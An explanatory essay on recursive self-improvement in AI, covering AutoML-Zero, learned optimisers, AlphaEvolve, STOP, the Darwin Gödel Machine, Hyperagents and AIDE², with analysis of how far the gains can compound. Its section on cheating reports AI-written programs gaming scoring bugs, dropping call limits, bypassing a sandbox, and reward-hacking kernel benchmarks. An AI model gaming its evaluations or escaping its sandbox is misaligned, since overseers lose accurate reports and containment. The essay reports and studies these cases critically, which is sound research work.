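By the 2000s, many AI researchers thought that learning programs would always eventually stop improving, and called the hope of unlimited self-improvement the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall gives three arguments for their view.

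The argument from experience is that every attempt had failed. Programs that learned from experience couldn't learn outside a fixed area, and general programs "learned" only when someone programmed them. The argument from animals is that no known mind improves itself without limit. Chimpanzees learn a great deal but will never build a chimp-level AI, and even humans level off in adulthood. The last argument is about inductive bias, the assumptions that let a learner generalise from examples. Stronger assumptions make learning faster but also narrower, so any learner fast enough to be useful would have a limited range.

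Hall gives several arguments against the fallacy. One is that life kept growing more complex as it evolved. Another is that an ideal predictor could, in theory, find every regularity in any data. No computer can run it, but nothing obvious stops programs from approximating it better and better. Hall also argues that a lack of engineered examples proves little, since living cells reproduce themselves although no factory does. Finally, Neanderthals kept much the same technology for 100,000 years while modern humans kept inventing, which suggests to Hall that some threshold separates limited minds from unlimited ones.

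He finds the scientific community the most convincing example. Individual scientists die or get stuck in their assumptions, but science as a whole has moved past one set of assumptions after another. He argues that if people can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of them. He concludes that unlimited self-improvement is possible, but only once there is a community of AIs at the level of research scientists. He therefore expects any takeoff to be slower than some people feared.

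Later systems are most relevant to the arguments from experience and inductive bias. Language models learn from text on almost every subject, so a useful learner no longer has to be narrow or programmed by hand. Hall predicted that early human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers, yet AI now writes most of the code at some companies. But a broad learner can still stall, as MetaRSI-v1 did when its gains shrank from one term to the next even with its revised improver. Hall's argument from science can also now be tested, because companies can run many AI agents together. The arguments about chimpanzees and Neanderthals are as hard to test as they were in 2007.

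Even if Hall is right that self-improvement has no limit, it could still slow down, as improvement has in Lenski's bacteria. His best example is science and technology, whose growth he describes as exponential, and the chip industry kept up that pace only by hiring more and more researchers. The example therefore supports progress without a limit, but not progress faster than exponential.

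## Programs that search for better training methods

Lenat wanted one program that would both make discoveries and rewrite the rules by which it made them. Most later researchers gave these jobs to separate programs. An outer program proposes a change to how a neural network learns, tries it on a network, and keeps it if the network scores well. In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) name Lenat's work as a forerunner. They also search for learning algorithms, but they "dropped the self-reflexivity requirement", so their search doesn't have to improve itself. Such a search is much easier to build, but it becomes self-improving only if the better networks somehow feed back into it.

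### What an outer program can change

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. The smallest possible one is prediction = w × x, with a single weight w. If w = 2 and the input x is 3, it predicts 6. Suppose the right answer is 9, so the error is 3. Training changes w to shrink the error, often by a rule like this:

new w = w + learning rate × error × x

The learning rate sets the size of the step. At 0.05, w rises to 2.45 and the prediction to 7.35, and a few more steps bring the prediction close to 9. At 0.25, w jumps to 4.25 and the prediction to 12.75, which is farther from 9, and each additional step increases the error. Large language models have billions of weights, but they are also trained by repeated small corrections, and their training can go wrong in the same way.

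An outer program can change the architecture, which is the formula itself (how many layers of weights there are and what connects to what). It can also change the update rule, or optimiser, which in the example is the line that adjusts w, or the low-level code that does the arithmetic on a chip. Faster code produces the same network sooner, while a new architecture or update rule may produce a better one.

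These changes also differ in how long they take to judge. Engineers can time a piece of code in seconds, but they have to train at least one network with each candidate update rule to find out whether it is any good.

### Learning algorithms built from arithmetic

Earlier automated searches had mostly rearranged parts that experts had designed. So many of the possible arrangements are good that picking candidates at random often works nearly as well as an advanced method. Real and colleagues wanted a search that could find whole learning algorithms with much less human help, so they gave it 65 basic operations at about the level of high-school mathematics, such as multiplying a number by a vector.

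Each candidate is a program with three functions. Setup fills the memory with starting values, Predict turns an input into an answer, and Learn uses the right answer to adjust the memory. The search starts from a population of empty programs. In each cycle it deletes the oldest program, picks ten at random, copies the best of the ten and usually mutates the copy. A mutation might insert or delete an instruction, change where an instruction reads its input, or replace a whole function with random code.

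Good programs are extremely rare in this language. Even when the task was to fit a straight-line relationship using only the necessary operations, about one random program in ten million did as well as the standard method. Lenat had the same problem when his heuristics grew too long to edit, and he dealt with it by redesigning the language. Real and colleagues mostly relied on testing more programs. They shrank the images in their tasks to between 8 and 256 numbers, skipped programs that behaved like one already tested, and dropped weak candidates early. This let each processor core get through 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second. At that rate, 10,000 cores would get through roughly 10 to 40 trillion programs in a five-day run.

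Evolution was about five times as efficient as random search on the straight-line problem, and its advantage grew as the problems got harder. In one test, the researchers generated data with a hidden "teacher" network and checked whether the search could recover it. When they scored programs on a single task, the best program contained the teacher's weights as constants. When they used 100 tasks with different weights, memorising no longer worked, and the search produced a two-layer network together with backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how each weight contributed to the error.

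They then moved to real images, where a program had to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and trucks. In 13 of 20 runs, the search's best program beat a human-designed two-layer network on pairs of objects it hadn't met during the search. On full-size images, the best program overall was right 84.1% of the time, compared with 82.2% for the two-layer network. Tuning the network had the same computing budget as finding and tuning the evolved program. On three other image collections, the program led by 0.4 to 3 percentage points. It contained several tricks researchers already knew, such as adding noise to the input and summing the weights from every training step.

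The search also adapted its algorithms to the training conditions. When Real and colleagues kept training short, all 30 runs produced a learning rate that shrinks over time, a standard human technique. With ten times as much training, only three of 30 did. When they supplied very few examples, eight of 30 runs evolved a way of adding noise inside the network, compared with none of the 30 control runs.

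An account published by SPE, the Society of Petroleum Engineers, gave the program too much credit by saying it replicated "decades of AI research in a matter of days". The search rediscovered methods that mostly date from the earlier part of those decades, and its language can't express convolution or batch normalisation, which the best image networks of the time depended on. The search also involved no bootstrapping, because the winning program classified images and did nothing to make the next search faster.

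### Update rules that train update rules

An update rule can itself be a neural network, called a learned optimiser. It receives information about each weight of the network being trained, including the weight's gradient, and outputs how far to move that weight. Researchers train the learned optimiser on many small learning problems, usually with a hand-designed optimiser. *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020) describes using a finished learned optimiser to train new ones from scratch, and compares this to a compiler that compiles itself.

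Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, removed the hand-designed optimiser from the process altogether. They started with ten learned optimisers whose weights were random, so that none of them could yet train anything properly, and had them train one another:

- At the bottom level, a learned optimiser trains small networks to do things like classify images or model text.
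- At the middle level, a learned optimiser from the same population adjusts the weights of the bottom one, so that it trains those networks better.
- At the top level, a fixed procedure chooses who does the middle job. About every three hours, it compares two optimisers on 100 tasks and keeps the weights of the better one, along with the optimiser that has been training it. Half the time, it then swaps in a different trainer at random.

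This ran for ten days on a cluster of 500,000 processor cores, or 120 million core-hours if it used all of them. At first, the optimisers learned slowly or diverged, as in the example with too high a learning rate. After several days, they matched Adam, a widely used hand-designed optimiser, when Adam used the same learning rate on every task. Training sped up because better optimisers also did the middle job better. By the end, they beat Adam even when its learning rate was tuned for each task.

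This comes closer to what Good had in mind than any of the older loops. The tool improved the process that made it, each gain helped to bring the next one sooner, and no person intervened. It is good evidence that such feedback can occur in machine learning, but much weaker evidence about how long it can last. The optimisers started from nothing, and the first improvements to a trainer that barely works are bound to make a large difference, as with Hart and Levin's compiler. The error on a fixed set of tasks can also fall only so far, so the acceleration on this measure has to end. Metz and colleagues' final comparison with Adam used the kinds of task the optimisers had trained on, so it doesn't show how well they would train a large language model.

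A more recent project found an update rule that works well outside the tasks used to find it. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by acting in an environment, such as a video game, and receiving rewards. The update rule determines how the agent changes in response. Researchers have traditionally designed these rules by trial and error, and the rules typically have the agent predict something specific, like how much reward an action will eventually bring. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), the project page for a paper in *Nature*, describes replacing the rule with a neural network called the meta-network. The agents also make extra predictions that the researchers gave no meaning, so that the meta-network could determine how they are used.

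The meta-network began random. A large population of agents, each in its own environment, used it to learn. The researchers' software then calculated how a small change to the meta-network would have affected the agents' performance, and adjusted the network to improve it. After many repetitions, the extra predictions had become useful, and some anticipated large rewards or how varied the agent's choices were about to become.

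Oh and colleagues trained a first version, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and tested it on two other collections of environments. They then added those collections to the training set to produce Disco103, and tested both versions on games new to both, including the dungeon game NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The discovered rules beat the best existing ones on some benchmarks and were competitive on others. They also worked for agents much larger than those used to find them.

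The rules improved as the researchers added more experience and a larger, more varied set of environments, which suggests that more computing could improve them further. But the discovered rule trains agents to play games, and the researchers' own method still trained the meta-network, so a better rule did not speed up the search for the next one.

### Language models that propose the edits

Nearly all random mutations to a program are useless, but a language model trained on a lot of code makes changes more like a programmer's. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a system in which a language model writes variants of a program and a separate evaluator filters out answers that are plausible but wrong. FunSearch beat the best known results on some important mathematical problems.

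Google DeepMind's successor to it, AlphaEvolve, dates from May 2025. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the loop:

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that returns one or more scores.
2. AlphaEvolve takes a program from its database, along with some other earlier programs for inspiration, and puts them and their scores into a prompt.
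3. Google's Gemini models propose edits to the program. A small, fast model supplies most of the ideas and a larger one supplies fewer but better ones.
4. The evaluator runs the edited program and scores it. It can start with easy tests and spend time on harder ones only if the program does well.
5. The new program goes into the database with its scores, and the process returns to step 2.

The database keeps good programs of different kinds in partly separate populations. This prevents one early success from crowding out designs whose descendants might do better, the danger that Rainey's bacteria illustrated.

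The edits can affect any part of training. In an illustration from the paper, the program to improve is an image classifier. The model suggests adding layers, which changes the architecture, and replacing Adam with a variant that keeps the weights small, which changes the update rule.

FunSearch evolved single functions of 10 to 20 lines, needed millions of samples from the language model, and did no better with a larger model. AlphaEvolve can evolve files of several hundred lines, needs only thousands of samples, and gets better results from better models. The last difference matters most for bootstrapping, because if AlphaEvolve helps to produce a better Gemini, the new Gemini can improve AlphaEvolve.

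Novikov and colleagues also found that the results got worse when they used only a small model, and when they gave the model the same starting program every time instead of the best programs found so far.

In mathematics, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous record for such matrices was 49, set by Volker Strassen's method in 1969. Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems, where it matched the best known solution about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. For many of these problems, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that search for solutions, rather than the solutions themselves. Each program had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far. In the sequence that produced the best result, early programs often made large gains from a crude start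 and later ones made fine adjustments.

AlphaEvolve, which uses Gemini, also improved a kernel that multiplies matrices while Gemini trains. A kernel is a small, heavily used piece of code. The matrices are too big for a chip's fast memory, so the kernel cuts them into tiles. The tiles have to fit in that memory, but making them too small wastes time on moving data. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for choosing the tile size than the one engineers had written, using the kernel's measured running time on Google's TPUs as the score. The researchers collected matrix sizes from real use, ran the search on half of them and checked the result on the other half. They didn't have to worry about wrong answers, because changing the tile size can't change the product.

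The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The search took days. Engineers used to spend several months on such work, according to Novikov and colleagues, or weeks, according to Google DeepMind's announcement of the system, *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

AlphaEvolve made other parts of Google's computing more efficient too. Its new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers 0.7% of the company's computing capacity, which would otherwise sit idle. It also sped up FlashAttention, a kernel that language models use to relate words to one another, by 32% in one important configuration. Its proposed circuit simplification for a TPU was less of an advance, because Google's chip-design software independently found the same waste at a later stage.

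Google uses the system much more widely now. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an account of its first year, it has become a regular tool for designing TPUs. It took two days to find better rules for what to keep in fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest language-model-style networks, and the chemistry software company Schrödinger used it to train and run its models of atomic forces about four times faster. The service became generally available in July 2026, according to an update to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria's *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (2025).

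### What 1% a round adds up to

Making the kernel 23% faster saved only 1% of training time because the kernel is a small part of training. A 23% speedup cuts the kernel's running time by about 19%. If that saved 1% overall, the kernel accounted for about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved no more than about 5%.

If every round of the loop cut training time by another 1%, training would take 0.99^n of the original time after n rounds, and halving the time would take 69 rounds. Novikov and colleagues call the gains so far "moderate" and say the feedback loop is "on the order of months". At one round every three months, halving the training time would take 17 years. This happens to be close to Proebsting's estimate for compilers.

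| Cut in training time per round | Rounds needed to halve it | Six-month rounds | Three-month rounds | One-week rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 34 years | 17 years | 16 months |
| 5% | 13.5 | 7 years | 3.4 years | 3 months |
| 20% | 3.1 | 19 months | 9 months | 3 weeks |
| 50% | 1 | 6 months | 3 months | 1 week |

Faster training also shortens the rounds, an effect the table doesn't include. In the most favourable case, a three-month round consists entirely of training, so each round is 1% shorter than the last and halving the training time takes 12.5 years instead of 17. In theory, infinitely many rounds would fit into 25 years, a slower version of the p = 2 singularity. But a round also includes choosing what to work on, searching and testing. If these set any fixed minimum on the length of a round, there is no singularity, by Ord's result.

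In March 2025, Forethought estimated that effective training compute, which accounts for both computing power and software improvements, was doubling about every three months. To match that pace through its own improvements alone, a loop with three-month rounds would have to halve training time in every round. A loop that cut training time by 1% per round would need a new round every 32 hours. Even doubling training speed once a year would require each three-month round to cut training time by 16%.

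But a round can contain several improvements. Training code has many components, and a company could run a search on each at once. Twenty separate savings of 1% come to 18%, enough to halve training time in about ten months if the company could repeat them every round. Novikov and colleagues expect people to set up more of these searches because they are valuable. Klarna's doubling and Schrödinger's fourfold gain also show that a single search can yield far more than 1%.

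These gains are hard to repeat. Specialists had already spent years working on Gemini's code, which probably explains why the search saved less there than at other companies. Once a kernel runs close to the chip's limit, further searches can save almost nothing, and better code can't cut training time below what the remaining arithmetic requires. To save more, a company would have to find new architectures or update rules that need less arithmetic.

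The feedback loop is also weak, because faster training doesn't directly make Gemini better at proposing edits. Google could use the saving to train for 1% longer, but that would improve the model only very slightly. Novikov and colleagues suggest strengthening the loop by training the next Gemini on the improved solutions that AlphaEvolve finds. The new model would then start with some of the ability that the old one reached only through a long search.

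### The need for an automatic score

Searching for faster kernels is much easier than searching for better ways to train Gemini, because kernels take far less computing to score. AlphaEvolve can use about 100 hours of computing on each candidate, but a new leading model takes about three months to train. Testing a thousand training methods at that scale would take 250 years one after another, or a thousand times the hardware all at once. Anyone searching for new training methods therefore has to score them on small models and simple tasks, and hope that the best ones still work at full size.

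Training methods found by search don't always work well on tasks or examples that weren't used to score them. Some of the programs in *AutoML-Zero* used an unrelated quantity as their learning rate because it happened to have a suitable value on the search tasks. It didn't on new tasks, and the researchers had to find those lines and fix them by hand. *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (2018) describes a learned optimiser scored on how well networks fit their training examples. It fitted those examples faster than existing methods, but the networks did poorly on new ones. When the researchers scored it on unseen examples instead, it did well on both kinds of example.

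People still do most of the work of deciding how to score programs. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a later account of AlphaEvolve's use in mathematics, the user typically supplies the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts used the system, found that they put in many months of effort to discover which constraints and rewards would guide it to valid solutions. So although a search may take only days, a round that starts with a new problem can take much longer. If an idea has to be tested with an experiment done by hand, as in much of natural science, AlphaEvolve can't score it without a simulation. Novikov and colleagues note that a language model could grade ideas instead, but they haven't optimised the system for this.

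The search procedure also stayed mostly fixed in these projects. Metz and colleagues let the optimisers train one another, but wrote the comparison procedure themselves. AlphaEvolve can evolve part of its own prompts: the language model suggests wording, and the system keeps the wording that leads to better programs. Evolving the prompts helped on the matrix problems, but the database, the evaluator and the order of the steps stayed as people had designed them.

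Improving the search procedure can greatly reduce the computation a search needs. Real and colleagues point out that, within two years, comparable searches for network architectures went from needing hundreds of graphics processors to needing one, largely because researchers chose better sets of designs to search through. People made those improvements, but some coding agents now rewrite their own scaffold, the code and prompts around the language model, so they can change at least part of the search procedure themselves.

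## Coding agents that rewrite their own code

The idea of a program that can rewrite any part of itself is older than language models, and the original version required much stronger evidence for a rewrite than a benchmark score.

### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how a mathematical formula can refer to itself. The program starts with ordinary problem-solving code, a set of axioms and a proof searcher. The axioms describe the hardware, the program's own code, what is known about its surroundings, and the value of each outcome, taking computing time into account. The searcher tries possible rewrites and proofs until it proves that switching to a particular rewrite now has a higher value than continuing unchanged. The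 program then switches to that rewrite, which may also change the proof searcher.

A Gödel machine compares each rewrite with carrying on unchanged, which includes searching for something better. This protects it from short-sighted choices. Suppose a rewrite makes a fault-repairing program 10% faster but deletes its proof searcher. The rewritten program would do better in a timed test, but a Gödel machine would reject the rewrite if its axioms implied that further searching would bring larger gains.

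Gödel's results limit the scheme. Any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the program has to skip some useful rewrites. Schmidhuber replies that people can't do much without a proof either, but people often adopt unproved improvements after trying them out.

The larger obstacle is that nobody can write suitable axioms for a modern AI system. As Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, a new testing tool might help a coding agent in one setting and confuse it in another. Proving that the tool helps would require deriving, from billions of weights, how the language model will use it on problems nobody has seen yet. Later systems therefore replaced the proof with a test. They make the change and score the new version on sample tasks. Tests are far easier to get than proofs, but a program can score well by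 luck or by cheating.

### An improver applied to itself

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, tried this with GPT-4. They started with an "improver" of about 20 lines. It takes a program and a function that scores programs, asks the language model for several better versions, scores them all and returns the best. Since the improver is a program too, they could run it on its own code:

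I_t = I_{t−1}(û, I_{t−1}, L)

Here I_t is the improver after t rounds and L is the language model. The score û is the average quality of the programs that an improver produces on a set of sample tasks. The model's weights stay frozen, so only the scaffold changes. Zelikman and colleagues therefore say the method isn't full recursive self-improvement.

The main task used strings of ten binary digits. A hidden rule labels each string by whether certain positions contain an odd or even number of ones, and the program has to predict the labels of new strings from examples, some of which are labeled wrongly. With GPT-4, the average score over five runs rose during the first three rounds, although individual runs sometimes got worse. One improved version of the improver also beat the original on five tasks that were not used to develop it. On a logic problem called 3-SAT, its solutions scored 75%,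 compared with 21% for the original. On a problem about where to place facilities, the score rose only from 20.6% to 22.1%.

The final version of *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* includes two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and the open model Mixtral, and with both of them the average score fell from round to round. GPT-3.5 started ahead of GPT-4, at 65% against 61%, because GPT-4 tended to write ambitious programs that ran out of time. But only 3 of GPT-3.5's 25 runs gained at least 3%. GPT-3.5 usually had sensible ideas but often wrote incorrect code for them. It might, for example, replace random pieces of text in a program, which does little harm to a short solution but breaks a longer improver. Because STOP keeps only one improver at a time, a bad round damages the improver used in the next round.

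### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine avoids this danger by keeping old versions. It starts from one coding agent with two tools, for running commands and for editing files, built around a frozen Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from its archive of agents.
2. The language model reads the parent's test logs and suggests one new feature.
3. The parent writes that feature into a copy of its own code.
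4. The new agent attempts ten benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive and attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents go on to another 140.

Every agent in the archive has some chance of becoming a parent, roughly proportional to its score and inversely proportional to the number of working children it has. If one agent solves 40% of its tasks and has four children, and another solves 30% and has one, the weaker agent is about three times as likely to be picked (30/1 against 40/4).

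Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, which tests agents on fixing real problems in open-source Python projects, rose from 20% to 50%. A separate run raised the score on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents made changes that a human engineer would recognise. They learned to view a few lines rather than a whole file, to replace one piece of text rather than rewrite everything around it, and to try several solutions and have the model choose between them.

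Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran two controls. In one, the original agent wrote all the modifications, even after its descendants had improved. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off, which suggests that the improved agents were also better at improving agents. In the other, the system had no archive and always built on its latest version, and it made very little progress. Two ancestors of the best agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, so a system that kept only agents that beat the previous best score would have discarded them.

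The gains carried over to other models and between benchmarks. When the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the model used during the run, the starting agent solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, they solved 23% and 33%. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's result, though the agent evolved on Polyglot improved SWE-bench scores only from 20% to 24.5%. The models' training data probably includes SWE-bench problems, but that would help the first agent as well as the last, so it can't easily explain the rise.

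The starting point explains part of the improvement. Zhang, Hu and colleagues made the first agent deliberately simple, and the run ended roughly level with the best open-source agent whose results others had checked, but below the best commercial ones. So the loop mostly caught up with what human engineers had already worked out. The run took about two weeks, or one new agent every four hours, and using the models was expensive.

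Successors have changed how the search works. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by the combined success of an agent's descendants. That makes sense if an agent's current score predicts its long-run success as poorly as current fitness did among Lenski's bacteria. Another system, Live-SWE-Agent, rewrites its tools while working on a problem.

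### Making the improvement procedure editable

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the step that turns test results into a suggested change, and the agents couldn't edit it. The design also assumes that an agent that does better on the test tasks will be better at modifying itself, which is plausible if the tasks involve coding but not if they involve, say, writing poetry.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed both restrictions. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which solves problems, and a meta agent, which can edit any part of the program, including itself. The researchers tried this on two tasks outside coding: predicting whether an AI conference had accepted a paper, and writing reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. In the robot task, the agents practised on rewards for walking forward and were then tested on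 writing one that would get the robot's body as high as possible, which requires jumping.

The table gives the median test score over five runs of 100 rounds, along with solutions that people had designed for the same jobs.

| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0 | 0.06 |
| Hyperagents | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Hyperagents, original meta agent throughout | 0 | 0.21 |
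| Hyperagents, no archive | 0 | 0.12 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0 | 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to each job | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Human-designed solution | 0.63 | 0.35 |

The zeros for paper decisions exaggerate the progress. The starting agent scored nothing because it gave its answers in the wrong format, while tossing a coin would get half the decisions right. The lead over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine is also too small to be statistically significant. The experiment does show that the system could adapt itself, whereas people had to adapt its predecessor.

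Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also tested the improvement procedure separately. They took meta agents that had evolved on papers and robots, froze them, and gave each one 50 attempts to build an agent for a new task, which was to grade solutions to olympiad maths problems. The median gain was zero for the original meta agent and 0.63 for the evolved ones. Transferring only the evolved meta agent gave 0.62, while transferring only its task agent gave 0.10, so nearly all the benefit came from better ways of making improvements. The evolved meta agents had created a record of which changes had raised scores, and a memory of hypotheses and plans for use in later rounds.

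This is good evidence that a loop can improve its own improver in a way that carries over to other work, but it isn't evidence of acceleration. When the researchers let the whole system keep modifying itself for 200 rounds on maths grading, it reached 0.64 from an evolved starting point and 0.61 from the original one, a difference well within the noise. Starting with the better improver saved time early on but didn't clearly lead to a higher final score. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say that their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement. The model, the tasks, the scoring and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents all stayed fixed.

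### AIDE² and the ignition test

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system Weco AI built to improve agents that do machine-learning research. An inner agent receives code and a score to raise, and edits the code until it has spent a fixed number of dollars, so it can't do better simply by spending more. An outer agent rewrites the inner agent. A rewrite is kept only if the new inner agent produces better solutions, as measured on data it never sees.

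In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites. Seven of them (numbers 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85) beat the best version so far, raising the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own commercial agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749 on the same tasks. After rewrite 6, each success took another 8 to 22 rewrites, and the waits did not tend to get shorter. Two other complete runs produced only two and four successes.

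Srikanth and colleagues then compared the agents on four benchmarks they had not used in the run. ALE-Bench contains optimisation problems from programming contests, MLE-Bench contains machine-learning competitions, and FML-Bench contains research code. In the fourth, the weather task, agents try to improve a physics-based forecasting model.

| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | FML-Bench | Weather |
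|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1,536 | 0.678 | 15.0% | 0.26 |
| Rewrite 47 | 1,713 | 0.730 | 19.7% | 0.80 |
| Rewrite 85 | 1,790 | 0.722 | 19.9% | 0.79 |
| Human-built agent | 1,511 | 0.708 | 19.6% | 0.40 |

The final agent clearly outperforms the human-built one on ALE-Bench, where the starting agent had already matched the human-built one. On MLE-Bench and FML-Bench, the difference between the two is within the margin of error. The final agent has a large lead on weather, but each agent was run only three times and the human-built agent's results varied widely. Most of the improvement came by rewrite 47. The later successful rewrites raised the ALE-Bench score less than half as much as the earlier ones and barely changed the other three scores.

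The starting agent always refined its best solution so far and put the entire history of its work into every prompt. The final agent divided its attempts among five styles of solution and used short summaries instead of the full history. The summaries made a typical prompt 7 to 50 times shorter, which left money for more attempts. The rewrites also added a rule for discounting lucky scores, but the rule never changed which solution the agent chose and survived only because it came with other changes that helped.

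The human-built agent did all the rewriting throughout the eight days, so the main run doesn't show whether the agents it improved could have done that job better. Srikanth and colleagues tested this separately in what they call an ignition test. They had the agent from rewrite 47 do the rewriting and compared it with the human-built agent, in three runs of 50 rewrites each. The average final grades were 0.780 for the evolved agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. The evolved agent got close to its final level after about 20 rewrites rather than 40, but three runs are too few to tell whether that was luck. More runs would have cost too much.

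### Cheating and outdated tests

Lenat had to protect part of EURISKO's evaluator from a heuristic that assigned itself credit for other heuristics' discoveries. Loops built on language models can also give programs credit they haven't earned. In an early version of STOP, some programs scored over 1,000% accuracy because they returned their predictions in an array of the wrong shape, which made the scoring code miscount the matches. For instance, if a program returns 30 predictions as a column and the correct answers form a row, Python's standard numerical library compares every prediction with every answer. If half of those 900 comparisons match, the code divides 450 matches by 30 answers and reports an accuracy of 1,500%.

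Other programs in STOP broke the rules of the search. The first improver limited how often it could call the language model. Revised versions often left these limits out as a "simplification", and when nothing else enforced them, the programs that ignored them scored better and were selected. GPT-4 also wrote 10,000 revisions of an improver that was supposed to run new code in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to prevent damage. It bypassed the sandbox in 0.42% of them, typically with a comment about efficiency. A written warning against doing so made no significant difference. GPT-3.5 bypassed the sandbox less than a third as often.

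With AIDE², by contrast, reward hacking seems to have become less common. Srikanth and colleagues asked its agents to speed up kernels, a kind of task that the run hadn't included. The agents could see how fast each kernel ran on its own, and the researchers then put the kernels into programs that train neural networks. They counted it as reward hacking if a kernel had looked faster on its own but then crashed or lost more than half of its speed-up. The rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 39% at rewrite 47 and 32% at rewrite 85, although nobody had selected for lower rates. A likely reason is that AIDE² evaluated every rewrite on data that the inner agent couldn't see, which favours solutions that work outside the visible test.

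The fall from 55% to 32% is substantial, but the rate comes from only 38 cases, and the final agent's lead over the human-built agent (39%) amounts to about three of them. The definition also counts unintentional failures. A kernel that crashes inside a larger program raises the rate as much as one written to fool the timer, so part of the decline may be better engineering. In one instance, though, the loop fixed a flaw it could have exploited. A scoring script failed every test case whenever a single one failed, and the final agent included a patch that repaired it.

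A test can also go out of date without anyone cheating. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, had language models repeatedly optimise programs that must check permissions before they act. Some of the optimised programs saved time by storing the result of a check and reusing it until the permission's version number changed, and they passed every test. The researchers then introduced delegated permissions, which someone higher up could withdraw without changing that number, and the optimised programs kept acting on permissions that had been withdrawn.

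The researchers updated the tests too, but in 22 of 48 runs the loop kept using the same unsafe program for the rest of the experiment. Each of those runs had a correct program in its archive, but the loop didn't select it because it ranked programs by their old scores. Retesting the archive fixed all 48 runs on the original set of tests, although three still failed on new combinations of events. An archive helps a loop escape dead ends, but its programs have to be retested whenever conditions change.

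### Why gains shrink under a fixed ceiling

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, argue that self-revision has to level off as long as the set of changes an agent can reach stays the same. The proof is short. Let V₀ be the quality at the start, B the highest quality within reach, and η_t the gain in round t. The gains can't add up to more than the room available:

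η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ B − V₀

If every gain is positive and the total is limited, the gains must shrink towards zero. An agent that starts at 20% on a benchmark has 80 points left to gain, so at most 80 rounds can add a full point or more. If every round adds at least some fixed amount, quality will eventually pass any ceiling.

The proof shows how such a loop ends but very little about what happens before that. A loop could accelerate dramatically for a while and still satisfy the theorem. For example, gains of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 points in successive rounds total 31 points, which fits under a ceiling 80 points away. Benchmark scores also cannot exceed 100%, so gains must eventually shrink even if the underlying skill keeps growing. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues say the difficulty lies in the assumptions, above all that quality has a fixed maximum.

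They then apply the argument to agents with frozen weights, using two assumptions. The first is that a new scaffold can bring better solutions within reach of the same model. For example, an agent that writes itself a script for running tests can check repairs that it previously had to guess at. The second is that each set of weights has a maximum quality that no scaffold the model can build will exceed. The progress of an agent rewriting its own scaffold may therefore speed up for a time, but its quality must level off at or below that limit.

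The argument depends mostly on the second assumption, which nobody has proved. STOP makes it plausible, since the same loop improved results with GPT-4 and made them worse with GPT-3.5. But a scaffold is ordinary code, and a capable enough agent could write a script that trains a stronger model. The new model's weights would then set the limit.

Running more agents doesn't extend what a system can do if it just picks the best answer, because one of the agents could already produce that answer. A majority vote can do better, but only if the agents fail on different tasks. When Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues ran 30 agents on 55 tasks, a majority failed on 23 of them, and all 30 failed on at least one. This counts against the simplest version of Hall's idea that a community of AIs could keep going where a single one gets stuck. However, the agents were very similar, since they used two Claude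 models with slightly different instructions. Models from different companies might make more varied mistakes.

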